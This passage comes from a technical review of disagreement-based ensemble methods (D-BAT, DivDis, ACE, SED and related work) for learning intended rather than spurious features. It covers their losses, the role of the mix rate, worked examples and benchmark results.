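ACE 0.1 was barely better than ERM on the worst group, and both scores varied widely. Its gain was probably small because the bound was far below the true mix rate. About half of the Waterbirds validation photographs conflict, so a batch of 64 contains around 32 that conflict, and ACE 0.1 selects only six of them. The heads are already closest to confident disagreement on those six, so harder photographs may never contribute. A low bound avoids forcing false disagreements, but it can leave the second rule only partly learned.

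In a second version of the test, one head learned from bird labels and the other from background labels. Worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6% ± 7.0 for ACE 0.5 and stayed about the same for DivDis, at 66.9% ± 3.2. ACE 0.1's background accuracy rose to 89.7%, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 54.3% ± 8.8. Labels for the spurious feature therefore did not make up for the low bound on the bird task.

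### The bound and irrelevant features

Daniels and colleagues name two main limitations. The first is that results depend on the lower bound. In the batch of ten photographs, a bound of 0.6 would require three photographs per group, but the batch has only two camels on grass and two cows on sand. Even if the heads had learned the two rules perfectly, ACE would pick a third photograph for each group and train at least one head to mislabel it. Daniels and colleagues propose choosing the bound from the loss on held-out data, but they describe their threshold as somewhat ad hoc, and finding the best value takes many trials.

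The second is that the heads may disagree by using features unrelated to the task while still classifying the source data correctly. ACE's repeated selection could reinforce the use of such features. If the first photographs selected for the two groups happened to differ in brightness, f₂ could start to use brightness on the target data, and later selections would favour photographs that fit this rule.

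ACE also does not penalise disagreement beyond the bound. A second head that reverses the background head's answer on every target photograph gives the answers that ACE assigns to the selected ones, so its total loss can be as low as the animal classifier's. DivDis penalises this complete reversal, whereas ACE only weakens the training pressure towards it, because its loss acts on only a few photographs at a time.

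The risk is greater if all the target inputs look different from the source inputs. Daniels and colleagues raise this concern about their language-model test, in which the target examples are also harder than the source examples. They suggest, but haven't tested, combining ACE with methods that make a network's representations of source and target inputs more similar, for example by penalising the distance between the two sets.

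The ACE paper is a preprint, and its comparisons with D-BAT and DivDis come from ACE's own developers. Aligned AI funded part of the work, as did a grant from the US National Institute on Aging, and a footnote describes the method as patent pending.

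## Choosing the unlabelled inputs and matching the loss to them

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE reach their lowest loss at different rates of disagreement on the target data. If the intended rules disagree at a different rate from the one that minimises the loss, hypotheses that don't follow those rules can have a lower loss than hypotheses that do. A developer therefore has to choose the loss and the unlabelled inputs together.

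### When the correct hypotheses minimise the loss

A pair of hypotheses is correct if one follows the animal rule on every target photograph and the other follows the background rule. A loss is *proper* if no other pair scores lower than the correct pair. Daniels and colleagues took the term from work on scoring probability forecasts. For two rules and two labels, they proved when each of the three losses is proper. They considered only the part of each loss that uses target data, and assumed that the correct hypotheses are completely certain. Since none of the losses can fall below zero, they worked out when the correct pair reaches zero on each loss.

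D-BAT's loss on an input is zero only if the two hypotheses are certain to give different labels. The average over the target data is therefore zero only if they differ on every input. The correct pair differs only where the rules conflict, so D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1.

DivDis is proper only if the animal and background rules are independent on the target data. With balanced labels, this means a mix rate of 0.5. If the optional label-proportion term is used, both rules must also give the labels in the proportions that the developer chose.

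For ACE, a correct pair ranks the target inputs perfectly. If each disagreement group has at least as many photographs as its lower bound requires, every photograph that ACE selects for a group belongs to it, and the loss is zero. If the bound requires even one more photograph than the group has, ACE has to assign a wrong label and the loss is positive. ACE is therefore proper whenever the lower bound for each group is no higher than the group's true rate.

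The 0.5 figure for DivDis can mislead when the labels are uneven. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate of two datasets and calculated the rate at which the two rules would be independent, given how often each rule gave each label.

| Actual mix rate | Rate needed for independence, CelebA-CC | Rate needed for independence, MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
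| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

On CelebA-CC, the hair and gender rules are independent at a mix rate of 0.75 and close to independent at 1. At a mix rate of 1, almost every face belongs to a dark-haired woman, so each rule gives a single label to nearly every face, and one rule's label is little help in predicting the other's. The mutual information is about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for two rules that always disagree and give both labels equally often.

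A proper loss isn't necessarily enough to find the correct pair. ERM is also proper, because the correct pair fits the source labels perfectly, but two background classifiers fit them perfectly too. ACE with a bound of zero is the same as ERM, so lowering the bound makes ACE safer but weaker. None of the three losses is *strictly* proper, which would require that only the correct pair minimises it.

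### The losses on 100 photographs

The example uses 100 target photographs: 40 of cows on grass, 40 of camels on sand, 10 of cows on sand and 10 of camels on grass. The mix rate is 0.2, and each rule labels half of the photographs "cow". The table compares the correct pair's score with the lowest score any pair can reach at the same confidence. Predictions are certain in the DivDis row. In the other rows, each hypothesis gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95, because D-BAT's loss would be infinite for a correct pair that was certain.

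| Loss on the target data | Correct pair | Lowest score | How a pair gets the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, mutual information | 0.193 | 0 | Disagreeing on 50 photographs, 25 each way |
| D-BAT | 1.90 | 0.10 | Disagreeing on all 100 |
| ACE, bound of 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Disagreeing on at least 10 each way |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 3.74 | 0.21 | Disagreeing on at least 25 each way |

For DivDis, the correct pair's mutual information is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193. The heads can reduce it to zero by also disagreeing on 30 photographs where the rules agree.

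When both hypotheses give the same label a probability of 0.95, the probability that their labels differ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the D-BAT loss is 2.35. When they give 0.95 to different labels, that probability is 0.905 and the loss is 0.10. The correct pair agrees on 80 photographs and disagrees on 20, so its average loss is 0.8 × 2.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 1.90.

ACE's training loss is the sum of two averages, one over the photographs selected for each disagreement group. With a bound of 0.2, ACE selects all 10 conflicting photographs in each group. Each has a loss of −2 ln 0.95 = 0.103, so the total is 0.21. With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 25 per group, including 15 on which the rules agree. Each of those 15 has a loss of −ln 0.95 − ln 0.05 = 3.05, which raises the group average to 1.87 and the total to 3.74.

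These scores leave out the source loss, which discourages disagreement on photographs that look like source photographs. Suppose D-BAT's first hypothesis is certain and the 80 photographs with matching backgrounds look just like source ones. The second hypothesis then minimises the full objective by giving the wrong label on such photographs a probability of

$$\frac{0.8\,\alpha}{1 + 0.8\,\alpha}$$

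At α = 5 this is 0.8, so the second hypothesis mislabels the source photographs too. At α = 0.01 it is only 0.008. The source data contains no photographs like the 20 conflicting ones, so the second hypothesis can disagree on those 20 at either setting. A small α could therefore, in principle, make D-BAT usable at a low mix rate.

### Accuracy away from the best mix rate

In their proof about linear classifiers on a square, Benoit and colleagues also worked out what happens at mix rates between 0.5 and 1. For DivDis they used a sequential version, DivDis-Seq, which freezes the first hypothesis before training the second. As the mix rate r rises from 0.5, the second boundary tilts away from the true, vertical one by an angle of

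$$\arctan\left(\frac{2r-1}{r}\right)$$

The tilt is 34° at a mix rate of 0.75 and 45° at 1. If test points are spread evenly over the square, the boundary mislabels none of them at a mix rate of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 25% at 1.

D-BAT's second hypothesis is the true rule at a mix rate of 1, but at 0.5 it becomes the exact reverse of the spurious rule and so mislabels every source point. In the proof, where predictions are completely certain, even a small share of target points that resemble source points causes this reversal. The change was more gradual when Benoit and colleagues trained real classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, with the second boundary rotating from the true rule towards the reversed one as the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5.

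A small neural network behaved similarly. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, D-BAT misclassified source points, while DivDis-Seq still fitted them. A developer can therefore detect D-BAT's failure from the source labels, whereas DivDis can learn the wrong boundary without losing source accuracy.

The pattern also held on MNIST–CIFAR and MNIST–Fashion-MNIST. Benoit and colleagues varied how often each digit appeared with each object in the unlabelled images, then tested on images that paired them at random. D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. On MNIST–CIFAR, accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other rates. The accuracy of both methods fell towards chance as the mix rate approached zero, because the unlabelled images then included almost none on which the digit and object rules conflict.

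These runs used large weights on the disagreement term, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. When Benoit and colleagues then used labelled validation data to choose the best weight for each mix rate, each method still did best at the same mix rate as before. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy, so a small α did not help D-BAT here, although the calculation above suggested it might. One possible reason is that vehicles are much harder to learn than digits, so a weak penalty may not push the network to learn them.

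The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where hair colour is the intended label and gender is the spurious feature. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Mix rate of 1 | Mix rate of 0.5 | Mix rate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |

Each method did best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but moving between rates of 0.5 and 1 changed average accuracy by less than two points. For DivDis-Seq, this may be because the hair and gender rules can be nearly independent at both rates when the labels are this uneven. Having some conflicting faces in the unlabelled data mattered much more than having the ideal number. Accuracy on a rare group, such as blond men, could still have dropped by more than the average.

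### Six datasets at five mix rates

The 2025 comparison by Daniels and colleagues covered more datasets and mix rates. They trained ACE, D-BAT, DivDis and ERM on six completely correlated datasets: clustered points on a plane, the two joined-image sets, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC. They ran each dataset three times at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, keeping the balance between the two kinds of conflict the same. They used labelled test data to decide which head had learned which rule. The score was the gain over ERM in accuracy on both rules, so a method had to learn both the spurious and the intended feature to score highly.

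| Method | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | Best of all methods at a mix rate of 0.1 | Accuracy fell as the mix rate rose |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | Best of all methods at 0.5 and above | Poor below 0.5 |
| DivDis | Its own best result was at 0.5 | Worse on either side of 0.5 |
| D-BAT | Its own best result was at 1 | Low median accuracy across mix rates |

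Neither version of ACE was best everywhere. The result for a bound of 0.5 fits the theory, because that bound forces false disagreements when the mix rate is below 0.5. The result for a bound of 0.1 shows why properness isn't sufficient. That bound should be safe at all five mix rates on the evenly balanced datasets, but accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. As on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, the low bound probably left the second rule only partly learned.

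The results differ slightly for worst-group accuracy on the intended label. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method across the range of mix rates. This is surprising at low mix rates, where the bound is too high, but the false disagreements may have mainly damaged the head that learned the spurious feature, whose accuracy this measure does not include.

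The main score may also understate how useful DivDis is to a developer who wants only the intended rule. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis learned the intended feature better than the spurious one, even though ERM favours the spurious one.

For this comparison, Daniels and colleagues chose the weight on each disagreement term at the datasets' default mix rates, mostly close to 0.5, and reused it at the other rates. They say the best settings varied little in early experiments, but elsewhere in the paper they expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate. The comparison may therefore understate how well D-BAT could do if tuned separately at each mix rate, though tests by Benoit and colleagues suggest that tuning would not remove D-BAT's dependence on the mix rate.

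A developer who expects the rules to conflict on nearly every target input could reasonably start with D-BAT. DivDis suits target data in which the two features are close to independent. ACE is better for a developer who knows only that conflicts make up at least some share of the data. As alternatives, Benoit and colleagues suggest combining several losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting unlabelled data with a mix rate that suits the chosen loss. Collecting such data is easier if the dataset records the spurious feature, since the developer can then sample the unlabelled inputs to balance it.

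### Telling source inputs from target inputs

A suitable mix rate does not help if the target inputs are easy to tell apart from the source inputs, because one hypothesis can then reverse the other's answers on the target data alone. Suppose every source photograph shows a daytime scene, every target photograph shows a night scene, and f₁ has learned the background rule. If f₂ copies f₁'s answers on daytime scenes and reverses them on night scenes, it classifies only 20 of the 100 photographs correctly in the example above.

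D-BAT's loss is much lower for this hypothesis (0.10) than for the animal classifier (1.90). With a bound of 0.2, ACE's loss is 0.21 for both. DivDis penalises the complete reversal, but it doesn't rule out a similar shortcut. If f₂ reversed f₁ only on night photographs that contain a tree, and half of the photographs with each background contained a tree, the mutual information would be zero. If trees were also unrelated to whether f₁ was right, f₂ would be correct on about half of the target photographs.

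Pagliardini and colleagues allow the source and target distributions to have no inputs in common. In that case, a sufficiently flexible network can fit the source labels and still label the target data in any way. The hypothesis that training finds then depends on what the network learns most easily. If night is easier to recognise than a camel, simplicity bias may lead the network to use night as a shortcut.

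The standard benchmarks give little evidence of how often this happens. In the joined-image sets and Waterbirds-CC, the source and target images are built in the same way and differ mainly in which features appear together, so a network has few other clues to which set an image belongs to. Camelyon17 is a harder test because the target tissue comes from another hospital, and both D-BAT and DivDis did well on it. Recognisable target data therefore doesn't always lead to the shortcut, but good results on one dataset don't show how common it is.

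The most direct protection is to collect target inputs that differ from the source inputs only in how the features combine. For the cows and camels, a developer would look for daytime photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, taken with the same kinds of camera as the source photographs. Resizing and compressing both sets in the same way also helps, since a network could otherwise learn to recognise differences in file processing.

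### Checks that need no target labels

The failures leave different signs, and a developer can look for most of them using only source labels and unlabelled target inputs.

| Problem | Likely sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The mix rate is too low for D-BAT | The second hypothesis mislabels source examples | Each hypothesis's accuracy on held-out source data |
| The rules are not independent, but the loss is DivDis's | The heads fit the source data but disagree too often or too rarely | The disagreement rate on target data, against a rough estimate of the mix rate |
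| ACE's bound is too high | ACE forces disagreement where the rules agree | Whether validation loss rises sharply with the bound |
| The target inputs are easy to recognise | The heads fit the source data and can disagree on almost any share of the target data | Whether a separate classifier can tell source from target inputs |

Performance on source data is more useful for choosing a model with D-BAT than with the other methods. Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT's loss on held-out source data closely tracked its error on test data. For DivDis, the two were essentially unrelated. For ACE, lower source loss went with higher test error, so choosing the model with the lowest source loss would tend to give a worse one.

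Lee and colleagues had found that average source accuracy was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they tested the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, where the source data contains exceptions that a purely spurious rule gets wrong. Under complete correlation there are no such exceptions, so source accuracy can't show that the heads have failed to separate the rules.

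Daniels and colleagues instead recommend the total validation loss, which adds the labelled source loss to the disagreement loss on held-out target inputs. Across five datasets, it correlated almost perfectly with ACE's test performance. For D-BAT and DivDis, it predicted test performance well only when the mix rate suited the method. This makes sense because, at an unsuitable mix rate, a lower disagreement loss can mean that the hypotheses have moved further from the true rules.

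The same loss can help set ACE's bound. Since ACE averages over the inputs it selects, its loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. For the correct pair in the 100-photograph example, the loss is 0.21 at bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, then jumps to 2.17 at 0.3 and 3.15 at 0.4. A developer can train ACE at several bounds and keep the highest bound before the loss jumps.

Daniels and colleagues tried this on four image datasets. The jump in validation loss was very strong on the two joined-image sets and moderate on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. They chose their threshold for a substantial rise after seeing the true mix rates and test results, so it may not work as well on new data. The jump also depends on the source loss discouraging false disagreement. If the network can recognise target inputs, it can satisfy almost any bound without losing source accuracy, and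 the validation loss may never rise. A loss that stays low even at implausibly high bounds suggests this is happening.

A developer can test whether target inputs are recognisable by training a separate classifier to tell source photographs from target ones. The classifier should have some success, because a cow on sand can only have come from the target set. If the sets are the same size and differ only in the conflicting combinations, the best possible accuracy is (1 + r)/2, where r is the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.2 this is 60%. If the classifier reaches 95% on held-out photographs, either the mix rate is about 0.9 or higher, or the sets differ in some other way that the hypotheses could exploit.

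Checking which photographs the classifier recognises most confidently should help to distinguish these explanations. If they are nearly all night photographs, the mix rate is probably not the cause. Daniels and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they suggest estimating the mix rate by detecting unusual target inputs. The detector would have to ignore unfamiliar-looking inputs on which the rules still agree.

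## Promoting diversity without suitable unlabelled inputs

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE need unlabelled inputs on which the candidate rules conflict. A developer may have none, because the model is not yet in use or because every photograph collected shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Researchers have tried making hypotheses respond to different parts of the source inputs, generating the missing inputs, rewarding disagreement on hard training examples, and adapting several copies of a model once it is in use.

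### Penalising similar input gradients

A model's *input gradient* is how much its score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For a classifier that uses only the background, the gradient is large on the grass and close to zero on the cow. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a collection of models on the same labels and penalise pairs with similar input gradients. They minimise

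$$\sum_{i} L_S(f_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k} \nabla g_i(h_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(h_k)$$

Here h_k is the k-th source input, or the features that a shared network extracts from it, and gᵢ is model i's score for its most likely label. The dot product is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. The formula contains no target data.

The penalty can still change predictions on other inputs. Near a source input h_k, a model's score is approximately

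$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h_k) + (h - h_k) \cdot \nabla g_i(h_k)$$

The source labels keep the first term similar across models, while the penalty makes the second term differ. The models' predictions therefore diverge as inputs move away from the source data.

Suppose a is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, b is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and a positive score means "cow". The first classifier's score is b. Each candidate for the second classifier in the table gives a cow on grass a score of 1 and a camel on sand a score of −1, so they all fit the source data equally well.

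| Second classifier's score | Its gradient | Dot product with the first classifier's gradient | Label for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0, 1) | 1 | Camel |
| (a + b)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | Undecided |
| a | (1, 0) | 0 | Cow |
| 2a − b | (2, −1) | −1 | Cow |

The penalty favours the two classifiers that classify the cow on sand correctly. The last one treats grass as evidence against a cow but still labels all four combinations correctly.

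This example is easy because the animal and the background are separate inputs. In a real photograph, one background classifier could rely on the top of the picture and another on the bottom. Their gradients would barely overlap, yet both would label a cow on sand "camel".

### Collages of four pictures

Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on four-picture collages like those in the DivDis experiment, where the digit, house number, clothing and photograph each predict the training label. To find out which picture a model uses, they used four test sets, each of which randomises all but one picture. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of the best model in each collection. Guessing gives 50%. The last row gives the accuracy of the same network when only the tested picture predicts the training label.

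| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Approximate upper limit | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit. With the penalty, the models specialised, and a typical model did well on only one of the four test sets. Teney and colleagues chose the best model for each test set using the test labels, but this selection can't explain the gain, since choosing the best of 32 ordinary models the same way gave results close to chance.

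The collages suit the method because each feature has its own region of the image. The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. In one dataset, the training photographs show activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. A penalty that only shrinks each model's gradients reached 67.0%, so the gain may have little to do with differences between models.

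Results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, are better evidence that the differences are useful. Teney and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, and the penalty raised the best model's average accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%. To check that they had not just picked a lucky model, they used the best model on paintings to detect horses and people in a different collection. Its AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.746 for the best independently trained model and at most 0.763 with the other penalties they tried.

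In the only comparison on Waterbirds-CC, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, no better than an ordinary ensemble (34.8%) and far below DivDis. Lee and colleagues, who developed DivDis, implemented the competing method themselves and may not have found its best settings. But the result fits the concern that models can respond to different parts of the same background.

Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that the collection will contain a good model. If there are too few models, a single model may mix intended and spurious features, while if there are too many, several may each learn a different part of the intended rule. They found that collections of more than 64 models seemed to help, but larger collections also leave more models to choose between.

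### Generating the missing combinations

A developer who knows that the background is spurious could paste cows onto pictures of sand. If nobody knows which feature is spurious, a generative model might recombine features without anyone specifying them. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) proposes this with a *diffusion model*, which learns to create images by removing noise step by step. The generated images replace target data, and a diversity loss encourages the hypotheses to disagree on them. The method is meant for cases where extra data is expensive and where several features may occupy the same area of the image, such as an object's colour and shape. Input gradients might not separate such features well.

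The paper reports that diffusion models can separate features that are fully correlated in the training images. This is surprising, because a model that reproduced the cow and camel photographs perfectly would never generate a cow on sand. The method therefore depends on the diffusion model generalising beyond its training data by recombining the features that matter.

The evidence that the resulting differences are useful comes from WCST-ML, a benchmark in which each feature perfectly predicts the label and on which diverse ensembles relied less on shortcuts. The benchmark tests the right problem, but it was designed to do so, and the researchers know which features to look for. With ordinary photographs, the generator might vary the lighting or camera angle but still show each animal with its usual background. Generated images may also contain artefacts, and a hypothesis could use these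 to recognise the images and reverse its answers on them.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) also uses generated images for this purpose. A year later, several of the same researchers wrote that it was still unclear how to apply disagreement methods at the scale of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. They tried using the training set itself.

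### Disagreeing on hard training examples

Their method, from Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, is called SED. It applies D-BAT's agreement loss to the labelled training images, with the most weight on those that the ensemble currently gets wrong. If ℓₙ is the ensemble's loss on image n and ℓ̄ is the average loss over the batch, the weight is

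$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}$$

Suppose a batch of four images has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. The average is 0.5, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4, and SED mainly encourages the ensemble to disagree on the last image. Early in training, all four losses might be ten times as high. The weights would then be a tenth as large, so SED has little effect until the ensemble has learned enough for its mistakes to indicate which images are hard.

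SED also saves computation by training only the last two layers of a large pre-trained network and by pushing apart one random pair of models per batch instead of every pair.

Unlike target data, these images have labels, so disagreement on them conflicts with minimising the source loss. If animal and background were completely correlated in the source data, training models to disagree on these images would defeat the purpose of the method, because a model that had learned the animal rule and one that had learned the background rule would agree on every source photograph, even the hard ones.

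The ordinary version of Waterbirds contains exceptions, and these are likely to be among the hard examples. An ensemble of four SED models had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 72.0% for ERM and 78.3% for both D-BAT and DivDis. This is a good result, since SED did not use the unlabelled validation photographs that the other two diversity methods used. DivDis still produced the best single model, at 87.2%, compared with 83.5% for SED.

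On ImageNet, the source of the improvement is less clear. Rubinstein and colleagues tested five-member ensembles on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for an earlier type of network, and ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of the same kinds of object. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary validation images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Seconds per pass through the data |
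|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | – |
| SED, one random pair per batch | 85.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 53 |
| SED, all pairs | 85.1 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 585 |

Comparing all pairs lowered accuracy to about the level of a single model. If disagreement on hard examples caused the improvement, we would expect comparing all pairs to work at least as well. Rubinstein and colleagues also noticed that random pairing sometimes produced diversity without any disagreement term, so much of the ImageNet gain may come from the pairing. Random pairing can't explain the Waterbirds result, because they turned it off for that test.

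SED did not improve generalisation with ResNet18, a smaller network. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 20.8%, the same as an ordinary ensemble's.

More disagreement isn't always better either. In one configuration, chosen for its ability to detect slightly corrupted images, the five models gave five different labels to almost every ordinary validation image, and accuracy was 1.0%.

### Why adapting a single model can fail

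Target inputs do arrive once people start using a model. *Test-time adaptation* updates the model on these inputs without labels, usually by minimising the *entropy* of its predictions:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x) \log p_c(x)$$

Entropy is high when the model is unsure and zero when it is certain. Minimising it can help if the model is mostly right but has become less confident because, say, the images are blurred.

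Entropy doesn't depend on which label the model prefers. If a model shown a cow on sand gives "cow" a probability of 0.3 and "camel" 0.7, the entropy is 0.61. Lowering the probability of "cow" to 0.1 reduces the entropy to 0.33 but makes the model more confident in the wrong label. Entropy is also zero if the model labels every image "camel" with certainty, so minimising entropy can produce a model that always gives the same answer.

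Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, treat this as another form of underspecification. They ran an existing adaptation method, DeYO, five times on images with zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were all between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate, so entropy would have been a poor way to choose between the runs.

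Adaptation can fail severely when images of the same class arrive together. On foggy images, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 33.6% without adaptation to 1.0% after adaptation with either DeYO or Tent, an earlier method that minimises entropy.

### Keeping the copies apart

Shamsi and colleagues adapt three copies of the model and average their predictions. The copies share all their weights except those in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The copies start from the same values, so each uses different optimiser settings to keep them from changing in the same way.

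A penalty then pushes them further apart. Let θᵢ be the normalisation weights of copy i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of its entropy with respect to the batch of inputs X. For K copies, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} H(X;\theta_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

This is close to the penalty of Teney and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this paper, but it uses the gradient of the entropy instead of the gradient of the top score. If two copies would become more confident in response to the same changes in the image, their dot product is positive and the penalty pushes them apart. (The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before the second term, which would reward similar gradients and contradicts the accompanying description.)

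They compared this with two other ways of separating the copies: rewarding different predictions and pushing the weights apart. The tests used the highest severity level of ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50. SAR is another adaptation method for a single model.

| Method | ViT, one image at a time | ViT, mixed corruptions | ResNet-50, mixed corruptions |
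|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9 | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 51.6 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
| SAR | 55.3 | 57.8 | 38.1 |
| DeYO | 60.6 | 57.1 | 31.4 |
| Three copies, no penalty | 62.2 | 60.6 | 33.1 |
| Three copies, different weights | 62.9 | 60.8 | 32.7 |
| Three copies, different predictions | 63.4 | 60.4 | 32.7 |
| Three copies, different gradients | 63.1 | 61.4 | 34.4 |

Using three copies accounts for more than half of the gain over DeYO in each column. The gradient penalty adds about one more point, but it isn't always the best. Rewarding different predictions was slightly better on single images, and SAR, which uses only one model, was clearly better for ResNet-50 on mixed corruptions.

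The gains appear where the explanation predicts them. About a third of the gradient penalty's improvement over DeYO on single images came from zoom blur, the corruption where DeYO's results depended heavily on the seed. On the foggy images that had caused a collapse, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 15.8%, while three copies without a penalty reached only 1.4%. But 15.8% is less than half the network's accuracy without adaptation.

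In ablations with the ViT on single images, accuracy improved substantially from one copy to three and then levelled off, while the computation needed to make predictions grew in proportion to the number of copies. On zoom blur, the dot product generally worked better than two other measures of gradient similarity. Accuracy peaked at λ = 0.3 and fell when the penalty was much stronger. Adding the penalty to Tent raised its average accuracy over seven types of noise and blur from 51.5% to 53.6%, so the benefit does not depend on DeYO.

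Most of these tests concern image quality rather than spurious features. Shamsi and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, where average accuracy was 86.5% with DeYO, 87.9% with three copies and 89.2% with the gradient penalty. They did not report worst-group accuracy for this dataset, so the improvement might not have come from the birds on mismatched backgrounds. All three copies start from the same trained model. If that model has learned only the background, changing its normalisation layers may not make any copy use the bird.

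## Choosing the network, the number of hypotheses and the training settings

A disagreement loss compares predictions, so it can't distinguish a useful second hypothesis from a useless one that disagrees equally often. Which one training finds depends largely on the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others. Simplicity bias is one example. The network's design and *pretraining* (earlier training on other data) affect this bias.

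### Disagreement without accuracy

Suppose every source photograph was taken by day and the target set has four night photographs: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. A network that can recognise night could fit the source labels and still label these four in any of 16 ways. Seven of those ways are:

- "cow" for all four, or "camel" for all four;
- the background rule, or its reverse;
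- the reverse of the animal rule;
- "cow" only when the animal is on its usual background, or only when it isn't.

Any two of these seven hypotheses agree on at most two photographs, so the set is very diverse. But none of them labels more than two photographs correctly.

Benoit and colleagues prove that this can happen with much larger target sets. They use a *Hadamard code*, a set of binary strings in which any two differ in at least half of their positions. If each string is a list of predictions for n target inputs, the code contains 2n lists. They flip the same positions in every list so that one list matches the true labels, then remove that list. Any two of the remaining 2n − 1 lists disagree on at least half of the inputs, and none is more than 50% accurate. With 1,024 target inputs, a developer could therefore have 2,047 diverse hypotheses, none of them more accurate than guessing.

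The proof shows that such sets exist, but it does not show that training finds them. To study the hypotheses that training finds, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on each hypothesis's labels, from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. A high *agreement score* means this type of network learns the labelling consistently.

On a two-label version of CIFAR-10, the true labels had an agreement score of 0.83 and random target labels had a score of 0.63. D-BAT's hypotheses scored 0.82 and DivDis's 0.81, so they were not arbitrary labellings, but their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%. On Waterbirds, the hypotheses learned without pretraining scored higher than the true labels, at 0.89 for D-BAT and 0.91 for DivDis against 0.84. These hypotheses were easy to learn but wrong, with worst-group accuracies of 25.3% and 28.9%.

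### Ten networks on two datasets

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. Eight were pretrained on ImageNet, either with labels or by *self-supervised* methods, which need none. The table gives average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, in per cent. The D-BAT figures are for its second hypothesis and the DivDis figures for its better head. SwAV, SimCLRv2, MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are self-supervised methods.

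| Network and pretraining | Office-Home, ERM | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis | Waterbirds-CC, ERM | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ViT, none | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 |
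| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
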